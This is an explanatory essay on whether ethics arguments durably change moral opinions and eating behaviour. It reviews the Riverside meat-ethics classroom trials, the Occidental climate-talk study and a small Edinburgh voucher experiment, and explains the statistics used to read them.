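# Do moral views changed by argument last, and do they change what people do?

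## What it means for an argument to change a moral view

Many moral philosophers hope that readers will accept their conclusions and live by them. To find out whether readers do either, researchers have given one group of people an argument, withheld it from another group, and compared what the two groups later said and did. The ethics of eating meat is a convenient test case because students disagree about it and receipts record which meals they buy.

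A student in an introductory philosophy course reads a ten-page essay arguing that the modern meat business causes a great deal of animal suffering, and that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify it. She discusses the essay in class for fifty minutes and decides that the author is right. Then she goes to lunch in the cafeteria, which is serving chicken.

### Four outcomes

A researcher can look at four kinds of evidence for whether the essay changed her moral view. The easiest to collect is her opinion on a questionnaire soon after the class. The researcher can also ask her the same question again weeks or months later. The third kind is her intentions, which a questionnaire can also cover, for instance by asking whether she plans to choose vegetarian food when it is available. The fourth is what she bought.

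An argument can easily change one of four things without changing the others: a person's immediate opinion, later opinion, intentions or behavior. A student may agree with an essay against eating meat and still order the chicken. By spring she may have drifted back to her old opinion but still be buying bean burritos out of habit. She may even reject the argument and eat less meat anyway, because ham now looks less appetizing to her. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) raise that last possibility in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, the best-known trial of this kind. They asked students for their opinions and intentions about a week after a class on meat and tracked dining-card purchases for longer, but they did not ask for opinions again, so the trial did not measure later opinion.

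The student's *first answer* is the moral judgment she gives before anyone offers her an argument or time for discussion. Her *revised view* is the judgment she gives after considering an argument, whether or not it differs from the first. This view may not be settled, since an hour of reading and talk falls well short of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. What she writes on a questionnaire is an *expressed opinion*, which may differ from what she believes. A *behavioral effect* is a change in recorded conduct, such as purchases or donations. Her plans and her own account of what she ate do not count as conduct. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that the Humane League, an animal advocacy group, has recommended that researchers use purchase data from retailers where they can, because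 people report their diets inaccurately.

The difference between first answers and revised views also matters to developers of AI systems, who train them partly on human judgments. They ask people which of two replies is better, or whether some action is acceptable, and adjust the system until its output fits the answers. Somebody has to choose the system's *training target*, the set of judgments it is trained to reproduce or satisfy. If the student would condemn factory farming after an hour's discussion but not before, a developer who asks her before the discussion and one who asks her afterward will train on opposite verdicts. Which developer has the better data depends partly on whether her later verdict lasts and whether she acts on it.

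### Delay, comparison and the wish to please

*Durability* is how much of a change remains at a later measurement, compared with people who did not get the argument. Measuring it requires both a delay and a comparison group.

A delay is needed because an answer from the same afternoon may show only that the student remembers the essay. Searching for reasons can also shift an attitude for a while by itself. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) cites work by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people who had to look inward for reasons for their attitudes temporarily changed those attitudes.

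A comparison group matters because opinions change even when nobody is arguing, and without one a reader would credit the argument with all of the change. Students follow the news and make vegetarian friends, and some people answer the same question differently the second time for no visible reason. (Researchers call the rate at which people repeat their answer *test–retest stability*.) In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a paper he gave in 1971, the Harvard psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg describes how he and his colleagues had junior high and high school students argue over moral dilemmas in class. Over four months, 35% of these students moved up one stage on his scale of moral reasoning, compared with 5% in the control groups.

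An argument's effect can also disappear without any reader changing her mind back. Suppose that a week after the class, 45% of the students who read the essay condemn factory farming, compared with 30% of the others, and that a year later 45% of both groups do. No reader has gone back on her answer, but the essay's effect is gone because the others reached the same view without it. The effect is the difference between the groups, so a researcher has to question both again to find out whether it lasted.

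The comparison also depends on the groups being alike at the start, which researchers usually achieve through random assignment. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, explains that when people are assigned at random, a difference in answers can be read as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise. A good comparison group can also stand in for missing first answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked for opinions only after the classes, so they have no record of what each student thought about meat beforehand. The students who discussed charitable giving that week show roughly what the others would have said about meat if they hadn't discussed it.

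Even with a well-matched comparison group, a student may tick "agree" because she has guessed what her teacher or the researcher hopes to see. A shift in answers caused by such guessing is a *demand effect*. Only the students who read the essay get the hint, so the effect appears as a difference between the groups and looks just like a change of view. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), which made "demand characteristics" a standard term, opens with a remark from 1908 about the subject's "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator."

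Researchers disagree about how much demand effects distort results, but the direct tests are fairly reassuring. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers were looking for. They report that this did not change the results, and that even offering money for answers that matched the researchers' expectations did not consistently produce demand effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the methods that experimental economists use, concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with the problem.

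Participants in an online survey answer strangers, whereas a student in a classroom may be answering the people who grade her. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, a review of earlier research on ethics teaching, points out that students in those studies often gave their answers to the teachers who had taught them, which could affect what they said. Purchase records are much less likely to be affected in this way, at least when the students do not know that anyone is reading them.

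### Why researchers expected different results

Kohlberg thought that people make moral decisions by reasoning. Feelings give them some of the material to reason about, but "the moral force in personality is cognitive," as Haidt quotes him. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs and that he cannot afford. He sorted their answers by the reasons they gave, whatever their verdict, into six stages that run from fear of punishment to universal principles of justice. He held that people at the top of this scale act on what they know. In one study he describes of a hundred sixth-graders, 20% of the children who reasoned from principles cheated when the experimenters gave them the chance, compared with 75% of the children at lower stages. Among college students, the figures were 11% and 42%.

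This does not predict that the student will skip the chicken. Kohlberg wrote that believing cheating is very bad does not predict whether a person resists it, whereas understanding the principle behind that belief does. On that view, the essay should change her lunch only if it improved her understanding of why suffering counts, and ticking "agree" does not show whether it did.

When Kohlberg's son was four, he refused to eat meat because he thought it was bad to kill animals. He held out for six months while his parents argued with him about justified and unjustified killing. Kohlberg told the story to show that children generate their own moral values. It also shows arguments failing to change a judgment the boy had already made, which is closer to what Haidt would predict.

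Haidt reversed Kohlberg's order of reasoning and judgment. In his *social intuitionist model*, a moral judgment starts as a quick sense of approval or disapproval, and people reason afterwards, when someone asks them to justify it. His opening example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer for it. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They give reasons that the story rules out, and still think it was wrong when they have no reasons left.

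Argument still has a modest role in Haidt's model. People share the reasons they came up with after making a judgment, and when those reasons persuade a listener, they do so by triggering a new intuition. Friends' views also influence people even when no reasons are given. More rarely, according to Haidt, people change their views through private thought. A person may reason her way past an intuition, mostly when it is weak, or may imagine herself in someone else's position and find that she feels differently.

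For the student this means that a description of a chicken shed might influence her view more than the essay's premises, and a vegetarian teacher she likes might influence it more than either. If she does argue herself out of a strong intuition, Haidt expects her to end up with a "dual attitude", in which she states the reasoned verdict but still has the old intuition. A researcher would then find that she had changed her stated opinion but not what she eats for lunch.

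Haidt also had a reply to figures like the ones on cheating. More intelligent people score higher in Kohlberg's interviews and also tend to be more honest, so the better reasoning may not have caused the better conduct. The objection is fair, since nobody assigned those children to a stage at random. But much of the evidence for Haidt's own model came from research on nonmoral judgments, and he presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

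The three researchers on the 2020 meat trial had the same disagreement. All three expected the class to change what students said. Cokelet and Singer, who had taught the material, also expected students to buy substantially less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference in purchases. He had suggested in his 2013 review that a class will have its largest effect on the attitudes students voice at the university and a diminishing effect on what they do elsewhere.

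### Reading the numbers

*Percentage points* are the difference between two percentages. In Kohlberg's sixth-grade study, 75% of one group cheated and 20% of the other did, a difference of 55 percentage points. The first group also cheated almost four times as often as the second. These two descriptions can leave very different impressions. A fall from 10% to 5%, for example, can be described as a drop of five points or as a halving.

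An *odds ratio* compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 75% of one group cheats, its odds of cheating are 0.75/0.25, or 3. If 20% of another group cheats, its odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 12, and dividing the second by the first gives about 0.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers use odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a purchase contained meat, because the standard statistical method for such outcomes produces them. When the outcome is common, an odds ratio can make the difference between groups sound bigger than it is. In this example, the first group's odds of cheating are 12 times the second's, but its rate of cheating is less than four times as high.

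Answers on a scale can be compared using the *standardized effect size*, or Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Schwitzgebel notes that, by convention, 0.20 is small and 0.50 is medium. The questionnaire in the 2020 trial ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). On the claim that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, students from the meat classes averaged +0.12 and the other students averaged −0.46. Dividing that gap of 0.58 by the standard deviation of about 1.67 gives a *d* of 0.35. For the plan to choose other food, *d* was only 0.16.

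A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together across people. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no straight-line relation, and its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between students' stated plans to avoid factory-farmed meat and the share of their later purchases that contained meat. Students with such plans bought less meat, but the plans account for only about 5% of the variation. Psychologists call this weak match between stated moral opinions and conduct the *attitude–behavior gap*. The match may look weak partly because a few weeks of campus purchases are a rough guide to anyone's diet.

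*Difference-in-differences* is the change in one group minus the change in the other. Suppose meat makes up 50% of purchases in both groups at the start of term, and the cafeteria then adds a good vegetable chili to the menu. Meat's share falls to 42% among students who read the essay and to 47% among the rest. The readers' share fell by eight percentage points, but it would have fallen by three without the essay, so the essay accounts for five. This assumes that without the essay both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot check that assumption directly, and it is most plausible when students are randomly assigned to read the essay.

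## Classroom trials that recorded what students bought

The 2020 trial took place in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in the spring and fall of 2017. The courses had 1,332 students. Graduate teaching assistants led weekly discussion sections of up to 25 people. For one week in the second half of term, about half of the sections discussed the ethics of eating meat and the rest discussed charitable giving. The lecturers avoided both subjects.

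### How the 2020 trial worked

Students in the meat sections read an essay against eating meat, "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" by the philosopher James Rachels, and then debated it for 50 minutes. Their section leaders also emailed them a link to an optional film, *What Came Before*, which is eleven minutes long, promotes vegetarianism and includes footage from factory farms. Later, 33% of the students said they had watched all of it and another 25% said they had watched part.

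The other students spent a similar week on charity. They read a magazine essay in which Peter Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life, discussed it for 50 minutes, and received a link to a film about hunger. This makes the comparison demanding, because if any lively moral discussion could put students off meat for a while, these students would have shown the same change.

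The reading gave students *one-sided exposure*, meaning a case for one conclusion without an equally developed case against it. It did not include an essay defending meat-eating. The section leaders raised objections in discussion, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues let them teach in their usual style and did not measure how evenhanded they were.

Assignment to the two groups was only partly random. In the spring, the researchers opened most sections in pairs at the same hour and slowly raised the enrollment limit of both from 5 to 25, so that chance largely decided which section a student joined. They could not do this in the fall. Students could not know beforehand which sections would discuss meat, so they could not choose a section for its topic, but a section at noon may still attract different students from a section at nine.

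The section leaders are a bigger worry. They knew the hypothesis and volunteered to teach whichever topic interested them more. Every leader who taught the meat material was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the leaders as well as from reading Rachels.

### What students said about a week later

About a week after the discussions, students could fill in an anonymous questionnaire for a little extra credit. Of the 1,143 students who remained in the study, 1,032 gave usable answers. Nearly all of the excluded students had missed the class. Among students from the meat sections, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those from the charity sections. They were also more likely to agree that they should feel guilty about eating it (37% against 25%). The gap was smaller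 on whether they planned to choose other food when it was available (42% against 37%).

The charity students' answers help test for demand effects. If students had been giving whatever answer their class seemed to call for, those who had just read Singer should have condemned luxury spending more than the others did. They did not, and they were less inclined than the meat students to say that they planned to avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the essay may have backfired, or that it gave students a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. The test is imperfect, because students may feel more pressure from a leader they know to be a vegetarian than from an essay about restaurant bills.

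Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical also varied by leader. In the meat sections, it ranged from 27% among one leader's students, which is no higher than the rate in the charity sections, to 59% among another's. With about 60 respondents per leader, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 20 percentage points, so part of this 32-point range is probably noise. The rest could reflect differences in the teaching or in the students.

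The film's contribution is hard to judge. Students who watched all of it agreed more often (54%) than those who skipped it (38%), but students who already disapproved of meat may have been more likely to click on the link. Even among students who watched no film, those from the meat sections agreed more often than those from the charity sections (38% versus 27%).

The researchers did not repeat the questionnaire, so nobody knows what the students would have said in December or the following spring. The receipts cover a longer period, but they don't show what the students believed.

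### What students bought

The researchers originally planned to measure students' behavior with vouchers. Shortly after the discussions, the university's dining service gave each student $10 to spend at the Barn, a campus restaurant that had recently added vegan dishes to its menu. Only 373 students used the money. Students from the meat sections chose vegetarian or vegan food in 18 of 185 purchases, and students from the charity sections did so in 18 of 188, about 10% in each group.

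Schwitzgebel and colleagues later obtained better data. About a third of the university's students pay for food on campus with their student ID cards, and Oracle, a campus vendor, supplied itemized records of those purchases. The researchers matched the records to students in three of the four courses, which gave them 13,642 purchases by 495 people. They left out the fourth course because it held its discussions too close to the end of the spring records. The students did not know that anyone would examine what they bought.

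The main analysis covers purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger. Cheaper purchases are mostly drinks and snacks, which contain no meat whoever buys them. The researchers chose this cutoff before analyzing the data and also reported results for all purchases. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat.

| Purchases | Group | Before class | After class | Change (points) |
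|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 or more | Meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% | −6.3 |
| $4.99 or more | Charity | 51.6% | 51.9% | +0.3 |
| All | Meat ethics | 28.1% | 24.8% | −3.3 |
| All | Charity | 27.9% | 28.7% | +0.8 |

The difference-in-differences is −6.3 minus 0.3, a fall of 6.6 percentage points, for the larger purchases and a fall of 4.1 points for all purchases. The two groups bought meat at almost the same rate before the class, which makes the flaws in the assignment less worrying.

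A few students who bought a lot of food could in principle produce a result like this, so the researchers also gave each student equal weight. Among the 277 students who made larger purchases both before and after the class, the average share containing meat fell from 55.9% to 44.8% in the meat group and barely changed in the charity group, from 53.3% to 53.1%. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated purchases by the same person and for differences between the groups and between the two periods, the odds ratio for the larger purchases was 0.72. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.54 to 0.97. For all purchases, the odds ratio was 0.82 and the interval ran from 0.66 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

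Those intervals are probably too narrow. The model treats students as independent, but they came to the class in groups, and only nine leaders taught the meat material. If one or two of those leaders were unusually persuasive, the result might not carry over to other teachers.

Very few students gave up meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked the purchases of the students who bought the least meat after the class and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class either. The overall fall came from many students buying meat a little less often. Some may have replaced a chicken sandwich with snacks, since the meatless purchases over $4.99 included things like several bottles of water, or a chocolate bar with Cheetos and mango slices. Others may have eaten meat off campus, which the receipts did not record.

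The vouchers showed no effect, but this barely contradicts the receipts. Students with $10 to spend on a meal chose meat about 90% of the time. The receipts of the meat group imply an odds ratio of 0.78 for larger purchases, and an effect of that relative size would lower a 90% rate to only about 88%. The voucher data could not distinguish such a change from none, since their margin of error was about six points in either direction. Still, readers usually have more reason to trust an analysis that was publicly registered in advance. The researchers did this for the vouchers but could not for the receipts, because they did not know what the receipt data would look like.

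In Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, Nina Strohminger, a psychologist who teaches business ethics and had no part in the trial, called the receipts "an awesome data set." She said she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

### How long the fall in meat purchases lasted

The effect showed no sign of wearing off, although Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected it to. Meat made up 47% of the meat group's larger purchases in the first two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period after it, so if anything students bought slightly less meat as time passed. The researchers also found no relation between the number of days since the class and the choice of meat.

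The trial had too little data to rule out that half of the effect disappeared after two weeks. Based on the counts in the paper, the meat group made 487 larger purchases in the first two weeks and about 440 afterward, and about 44% of the later ones included meat. The margin of error for the difference between the two periods is at least six percentage points, as large as the effect itself.

The follow-up was also short for most students. The majority had their discussion between November 3 and December 1, and the records ended on December 29, with few purchases in the last two weeks. When a reader of the conference poster that presented early results (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2019) suggested checking purchases after one month and after six, Schwitzgebel replied that for most participants the data covered "a few weeks' purchases." Students in the one spring course with usable receipts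 had their discussion in mid-May, and their records stopped in June and resumed from October to December. The researchers saw no fading among these students either, but overall they estimated only that the effect lasts "at least several weeks."

Strohminger suspected that another nudge might undo the effect. The trial did not test this because nobody gave the students a second nudge.

### The replication

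Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases would not change, partly because ethics professors who condemn meat seem to eat about as much of it as their colleagues do. In *Yep, It Replicates! Students Eat Less Meat After Studying the Ethics* (2021), he writes that he was nervous the first result was a fluke. The three researchers therefore ran a second trial at Riverside in the fall of 2019, with 730 students in three courses, and this time registered their main tests of the purchase data in advance.

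Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) describe several changes to the design in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They collected students' first answers with a questionnaire in the first week of term. Most of the section leaders were not vegetarians. About half of the sections began with the film *What Came Before*. Students who did not want to watch it could leave the room, and only one did. The other sections did not see the film, and the researchers encouraged their leaders to keep the discussion relatively unemotional.

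The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% afterward. Some of this 17-point rise might have happened anyway, since the two questionnaires were five or six weeks apart and every student in these courses studied meat ethics, which left no comparison group for opinion. But the 2020 trial, which had a comparison group, found a gap of 14 points, and when the researchers ran a similar exercise in two courses in the spring of 2019, agreement rose from 33% to 55%. Events outside the classroom are unlikely to have produced a change of this size each time.

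The replication adds a baseline measure, but it does not show whether students' revised views lasted. Its second questionnaire went out one to five days after the discussions, even sooner than in the 2020 trial.

For purchases, the researchers compared the students with 226 others who had neighboring ID numbers but were not taking any of the three courses. The university issues ID numbers roughly in order of first enrollment, so the comparison students had probably enrolled at about the same time. However, students were not randomly assigned to take philosophy, and those who choose it may differ from those who don't. The table shows how often purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat.

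| Group | Before class | After class | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison students | 52.0% | 53.0% | +1.0 |
| All students who studied meat ethics | 50.7% | 41.8% | −8.9 |
| Sections with the film | 51.4% | 36.7% | −14.7 |
| Sections without the film | 50.0% | 46.8% | −3.2 |

The difference-in-differences is a fall of 9.9 points, compared with 6.6 in the 2020 trial. For purchases of any price, it is 6.4 points, compared with 4.1. These larger estimates do not show that the second class worked better. The researchers had expected receipts from about 240 of the students they taught but got them from only 113. With so few students, they had about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the 2020 trial. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate its size, because only a large estimate stands out from the noise.

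The film made no detectable difference to students' stated views. Agreement rose from 35% to 51% in the sections that saw it and from 37% to 56% in those that did not. Among larger purchases, however, meat's share fell mostly for students who had seen the film, and the small decline among the others could easily be chance. The contrast is weaker when cheaper purchases are included, with meat falling from 30% to 21% of purchases with the film and from 30% to 25% without it. The second decline was only just statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that students do not need to see the film to change what they buy. The evidence somewhat supports this, but it comes from only 57 students in the sections without the film.

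Their conclusion about the leaders' diets is better supported. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell by eight points in both groups, from 46% to 38% among students with vegetarian leaders and from 51% to 43% among students whose leaders ate meat, though the first drop fell just short of statistical significance. The equal drops answer the most obvious objection to the 2020 trial. The leaders' diets may still have influenced what students said, since students whose leaders revealed that they were vegetarian were more critical of meat on the questionnaire than students whose leaders revealed that they ate it.

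Schwitzgebel and colleagues had also hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more. Records from earlier in 2019 were unusable because the dining service was changing computer systems, and then the pandemic closed the campus dining centers. The purchase records end on January 13, 2020, about ten weeks after the class.

### Whether changed opinions explain the changed purchases

The class may have changed what students bought for lunch by changing their opinions. If so, students who condemn factory farming should buy much less meat than those who do not.

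Students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical bought meat somewhat less often than other students. In the 2020 trial, the correlation between agreeing and the share of later purchases containing meat was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between students. In the replication, students who agreed bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases after the class, compared with 50% for the others. Even students who had said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month bought meat in 32% of these purchases.

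A rough estimate from these figures, which neither paper includes, is that the change in opinion explains a little under a third of the change in buying. The share of students who agreed rose by 17 points, and students who agreed bought meat 15 points less often than those who didn't. If every student who came to agree also began to buy meat as rarely as the others who agreed, meat's share of purchases would fall by 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points. It actually fell by 8.9 points. With the 14-point difference in opinion from the 2020 trial and the same 15-point gap, the estimate is 2.1 points out of 6.6, about the same fraction.

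This estimate may be too low. A single questionnaire item measures opinion crudely, and random error in the answers makes the gap between agreeing and disagreeing students look smaller than it is. The calculation also misses smaller shifts in opinion. It counts a student who moved from "strongly disagree" to neutral as unchanged, though she may well have started to hesitate before buying chicken.

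But the estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that a correlation is causal. Students who already ate little meat may have found it easier to agree that eating it is wrong. The figures also come from different groups of students. The opinion figures describe the 518 who answered both questionnaires, whereas the gap in purchases comes from the minority who paid with their cards.

The conclusion would hold even if the true gap in purchases were 30 points instead of 15. The change in opinion would then explain 5.1 points, still well short of 8.9. To account for all 8.9 points, students who came to agree would have had to cut the share of their purchases containing meat by 52 points. They could not have done that, because only about half of their larger purchases contained meat to begin with.

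The film results also suggest that changed opinions were not the main reason the class affected what students bought in the cafeteria. Students who saw the film and students who did not changed their opinions by similar amounts, but they cut back on the larger purchases by different amounts. This evidence is tentative because there were so few students.

One likely explanation is that the class led some students to act on a view they already held. In the replication, 37% condemned factory-farmed meat before the class, and many of them presumably ate it anyway. Hearing the case again may have led some of them to decide, for instance, to have the vegetarian option at lunch the next day, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues call a change in implementation intentions. Their purchases would then change without any change in their answers. Other students may have found meat less appealing.

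Opinions can also change without any detectable change in eating. Feltz, Caton and colleagues, in *Educational Interventions and Animal Consumption*, randomly assigned 267 undergraduates to various materials, including an essay by Rachels against eating factory-farmed animals and, for the comparison group, a short video about making coffee. A week later, those who had read Rachels were still less inclined than the coffee group to put human interests above those of animals, and less ready to defend eating meat as normal or natural. But they did not report eating animal products detectably less often. With about 50 people per group and data on only one day's eating, the experiment could easily have missed a change as small as the one at Riverside.

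### Argument, emotion and social influence

Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe three ways the class could have changed what students thought or bought. The first is rational argument, together with the facts it relies on. A student might conclude that Rachels is right, that the objections fail and that she herself has no special excuse. The second is emotion, such as disgust or guilt about how the animals live. The third is social influence. A student who hears classmates or a teacher support vegetarianism may see it as more normal, or as something she could manage herself.

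After the 2020 trial, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most, followed by the emotional impact of the film and then rational argument. His fellow researchers, Cokelet and Singer, thought that reason might have played a bigger role.

The replication found some evidence for the influence of both argument and emotion. Agreement rose just as much in the sections that saw no film and had a calmer discussion, which suggests that argument mattered. But a calm discussion of factory farming can still upset people, and Rachels describes the suffering of animals in some detail. The students who saw the film seem to have cut back more on meat, which suggests that emotion also had an effect.

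The leaders' diets had no detectable effect on purchases, which counts against the idea that students were imitating them. But classmates may have influenced one another. Near the end of each class in the replication, the leader invited students to pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours and then left the room. Students pledged by drawing a figure on a shared sheet of paper, so the signatures were anonymous, but everyone could see who went up to draw. Overall, 39% pledged, with rates ranging from 5% to 79% across sections. One leader reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. About three-quarters of those who later reported pledging said that they had kept their word.

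Leaders may have influenced the pledges too. Across the replication and four earlier courses, 39% of students pledged when their leader had mentioned being vegetarian, compared with 22% when the leader had mentioned eating meat. Leaders chose whether to mention their diets, so the two sets of classes may have differed in other ways.

A one-day pledge made in front of classmates doesn't measure what students buy for lunch over a month. At Riverside, every student in the meat sections was assigned the essay and discussed it with a group, so researchers can't tell how much the argument itself affected those purchases. To find out, they would need receipts from students who only read the essay and from others who learned the same facts about farms without any argument.

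## Longer trials and pooled evidence on eating less meat

The Riverside records stopped about ten weeks after the second class. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante tracked students' meals at Occidental College in Los Angeles for more than two and a half years after a single talk. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023) reports that students who heard the talk ate meat less often and did not return to their old habits.

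### The Occidental talk

The trial began in the fall of 2017 with ten economics classes. A coin flip decided which five would hear a 50-minute guest talk about meat and which five would hear a talk about economic inequality.

The speaker spent about 25 minutes on climate change. Students learned that meat accounts for roughly 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and that beef is much worse than chicken or fish. The next 20 minutes covered health, including the claim that Americans eat three times as much meat as experts consider healthy. Students also played a game in which they picked the food with the lower carbon footprint, and received a list of the plant-based meals in the dining halls. At the end, the speaker urged them to eat less meat to fight climate change.

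The talk gave students information and asked them to change their diet, rather than making a philosophical argument about animals. A student who ate less meat to protect her heart had not revised a moral view, and a student who already felt responsible for the climate may have learned only that beef harms it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the trial as relevant to ethics teaching because climate change is an ethical issue, but they note that the health material makes it unclear how much ethics contributed to the result. The trial is better evidence about how long a change in behavior can last after one class than about how long people stay persuaded by a moral argument.

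The study has unusually detailed evidence of what students chose to eat. Students who live on campus must have a meal plan, and cashiers recorded which main course each student took. The 213 participants made 103,375 meal selections, or about 485 each, compared with about 28 purchases per student in the 2020 Riverside trial. Every food station offered at least one vegetarian or vegan main course, and the menus hardly changed over the three years.

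Relative to the control group, the chance that a meal contained meat fell by 5.6 percentage points, about 9% of its usual level. The chance of a vegetarian or vegan main course rose by 4.1 points. Salad bar meals probably account for the remaining 1.5 points. Cashiers did not record whether those salads contained meat, so the true fall in meat eating may be slightly smaller.

### Whether the effect faded

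Published accounts disagree about how long the effect lasted. In 2021, when the Occidental researchers had published only their first year of data, Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote that meat's share of purchases in the treated classes fell from about 58% to about 54% after the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The control group stayed at 65–67%. But the 2023 paper reports no reversal.

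Two summaries of the first-year results help explain the difference. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* and Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* both report that the effect was strongest in the semester of the talk but statistically significant over the full academic year. A large effect in the fall and a weak one in the spring would fit all of these descriptions, because the average over the year can be significant even if little of the effect remains in May.

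Schwitzgebel and colleagues also seem to have described the raw share of purchases that contained meat. That share can rise even if no student chooses meat more often, for instance if the students who eat the least meat start skipping dinner. This is less of a problem for Jalil and colleagues' estimates, because their model compares each student's meals before and after the talk and adjusts for the date and the hour.

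The later data settle most of the disagreement. If the effect had disappeared for good by spring 2018, it should be absent in the second and third years. The table gives the change in the chance that a meal contained meat, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Period | All participants | 95% interval, all participants | The 145 students present all three years |
|---|---|---|---|
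| Year 1 | −4.6 | −8.4 to −1.0 | −7.5 |
| Year 2 | −6.4 | −12.5 to −1.2 | −7.9 |
| Year 3 | −9.7 | −14.4 to −4.1 | −9.7 |
| All years | −5.6 | −8.8 to −2.2 | −8.4 |

The effect was therefore still there in the second and third years. It is harder to tell how far it dipped in the first spring, because Jalil and colleagues chart the effect for each of the six semesters but tabulate it only by year. The "three years" are academic years, running from the first talk on October 17, 2017, to the end of the records on May 7, 2020.

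Among all participants, the effect seems to double between the first year and the third, mostly because some students left the sample. The 145 students who bought meals in all three years had already cut back by 7.5 points in the first year, which implies that the other 68 had barely cut back. As those 68 graduated or stopped using the dining halls, the average moved closer to that of the students who had cut back. When Jalil and colleagues estimated all three years in one model, the effect on meat did not differ significantly between years.

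Both groups kept 68% of their students, so the talk does not seem to have made anyone stop eating in the dining halls. But the students who stayed may not be typical. At least 24 of those who dropped out of the records were in their first or second year when the trial began, so graduation probably does not explain their absence. The 5.6-point figure is a safer estimate of the talk's effect than the 8.4-point one.

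All of the yearly estimates use the same baseline, the few weeks before the talk. In those weeks, meat made up 59% of the treated students' meals and 66% of the control students', so a drift back toward the average would have hidden an effect of the talk. If the treated students had instead been eating an unusually large amount of meat, a return to normal would have looked like a lasting effect.

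### Ten classes

The coin flip assigned whole classes, so in one sense the trial has ten participants, and standard formulas tend to overstate certainty with so few. Jalil and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a *wild bootstrap*. This method assumes there is no effect, creates many artificial versions of the data by randomly flipping the sign of each class's unexplained variation, and counts how often a result as large as the real one appears.

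The p-value, which is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, rose from below 0.001 in the main analysis to 0.006. The intervals in the table come from this bootstrap, and even the interval for the first year excludes zero. This is good evidence, but ten classes cannot support much greater confidence because there are only 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five.

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante had chosen their main outcome, the split between meat and vegetarian or vegan meals, before the first talk. Their trial registration, *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior* (2017), also described the ten classes as "primarily intended as a pilot" for a larger study in 2018–2019. They did not make their analysis plan public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the analysis they eventually ran.

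It is unclear why the change lasted. According to Faunalytics, the talk had the most effect on students who said it had persuaded or motivated them, and less on those who said it had only informed them. This suggests that the talk's appeal mattered as well as its facts, though students who were about to change their diet anyway may have been more likely to say it had persuaded them. By the third year, some students may have been choosing meatless meals out of habit, and the purchase records cannot show whether they still accepted the reasons they had heard in 2017.

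### Videos and a single meal

Researchers in Britain have reported much larger differences, but they recorded only one meal per person. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Edinburgh in which 40 people watched a 42-minute video about the environmental costs of animal farming and another 30 watched a film of similar length about community-owned renewable energy. Everyone received a voucher for a sandwich at a local café and had four weeks to use it before the researchers revealed what the study was about. The café staff marked on each voucher whether its owner had ordered meat, without knowing which video that person had seen.

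Of those who had watched the farming video, 16 of 22 (72.7%) chose a vegetarian or vegan sandwich, compared with 5 of 17 (29.4%) in the control group. With only 39 people, the margin of error on this 43-point gap is almost 30 points in either direction. Hankins and colleagues had aimed for at least 88 participants, but many of the 70 they recruited never used their vouchers. They also had not registered their hypothesis in advance.

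Participants may also have acted as they thought the researchers wanted, which is called a demand effect. The recruitment notices mentioned that the researchers might track the vouchers, and participants who had just watched a video about cattle could have guessed why. The larger voucher test at Riverside found no difference between the groups.

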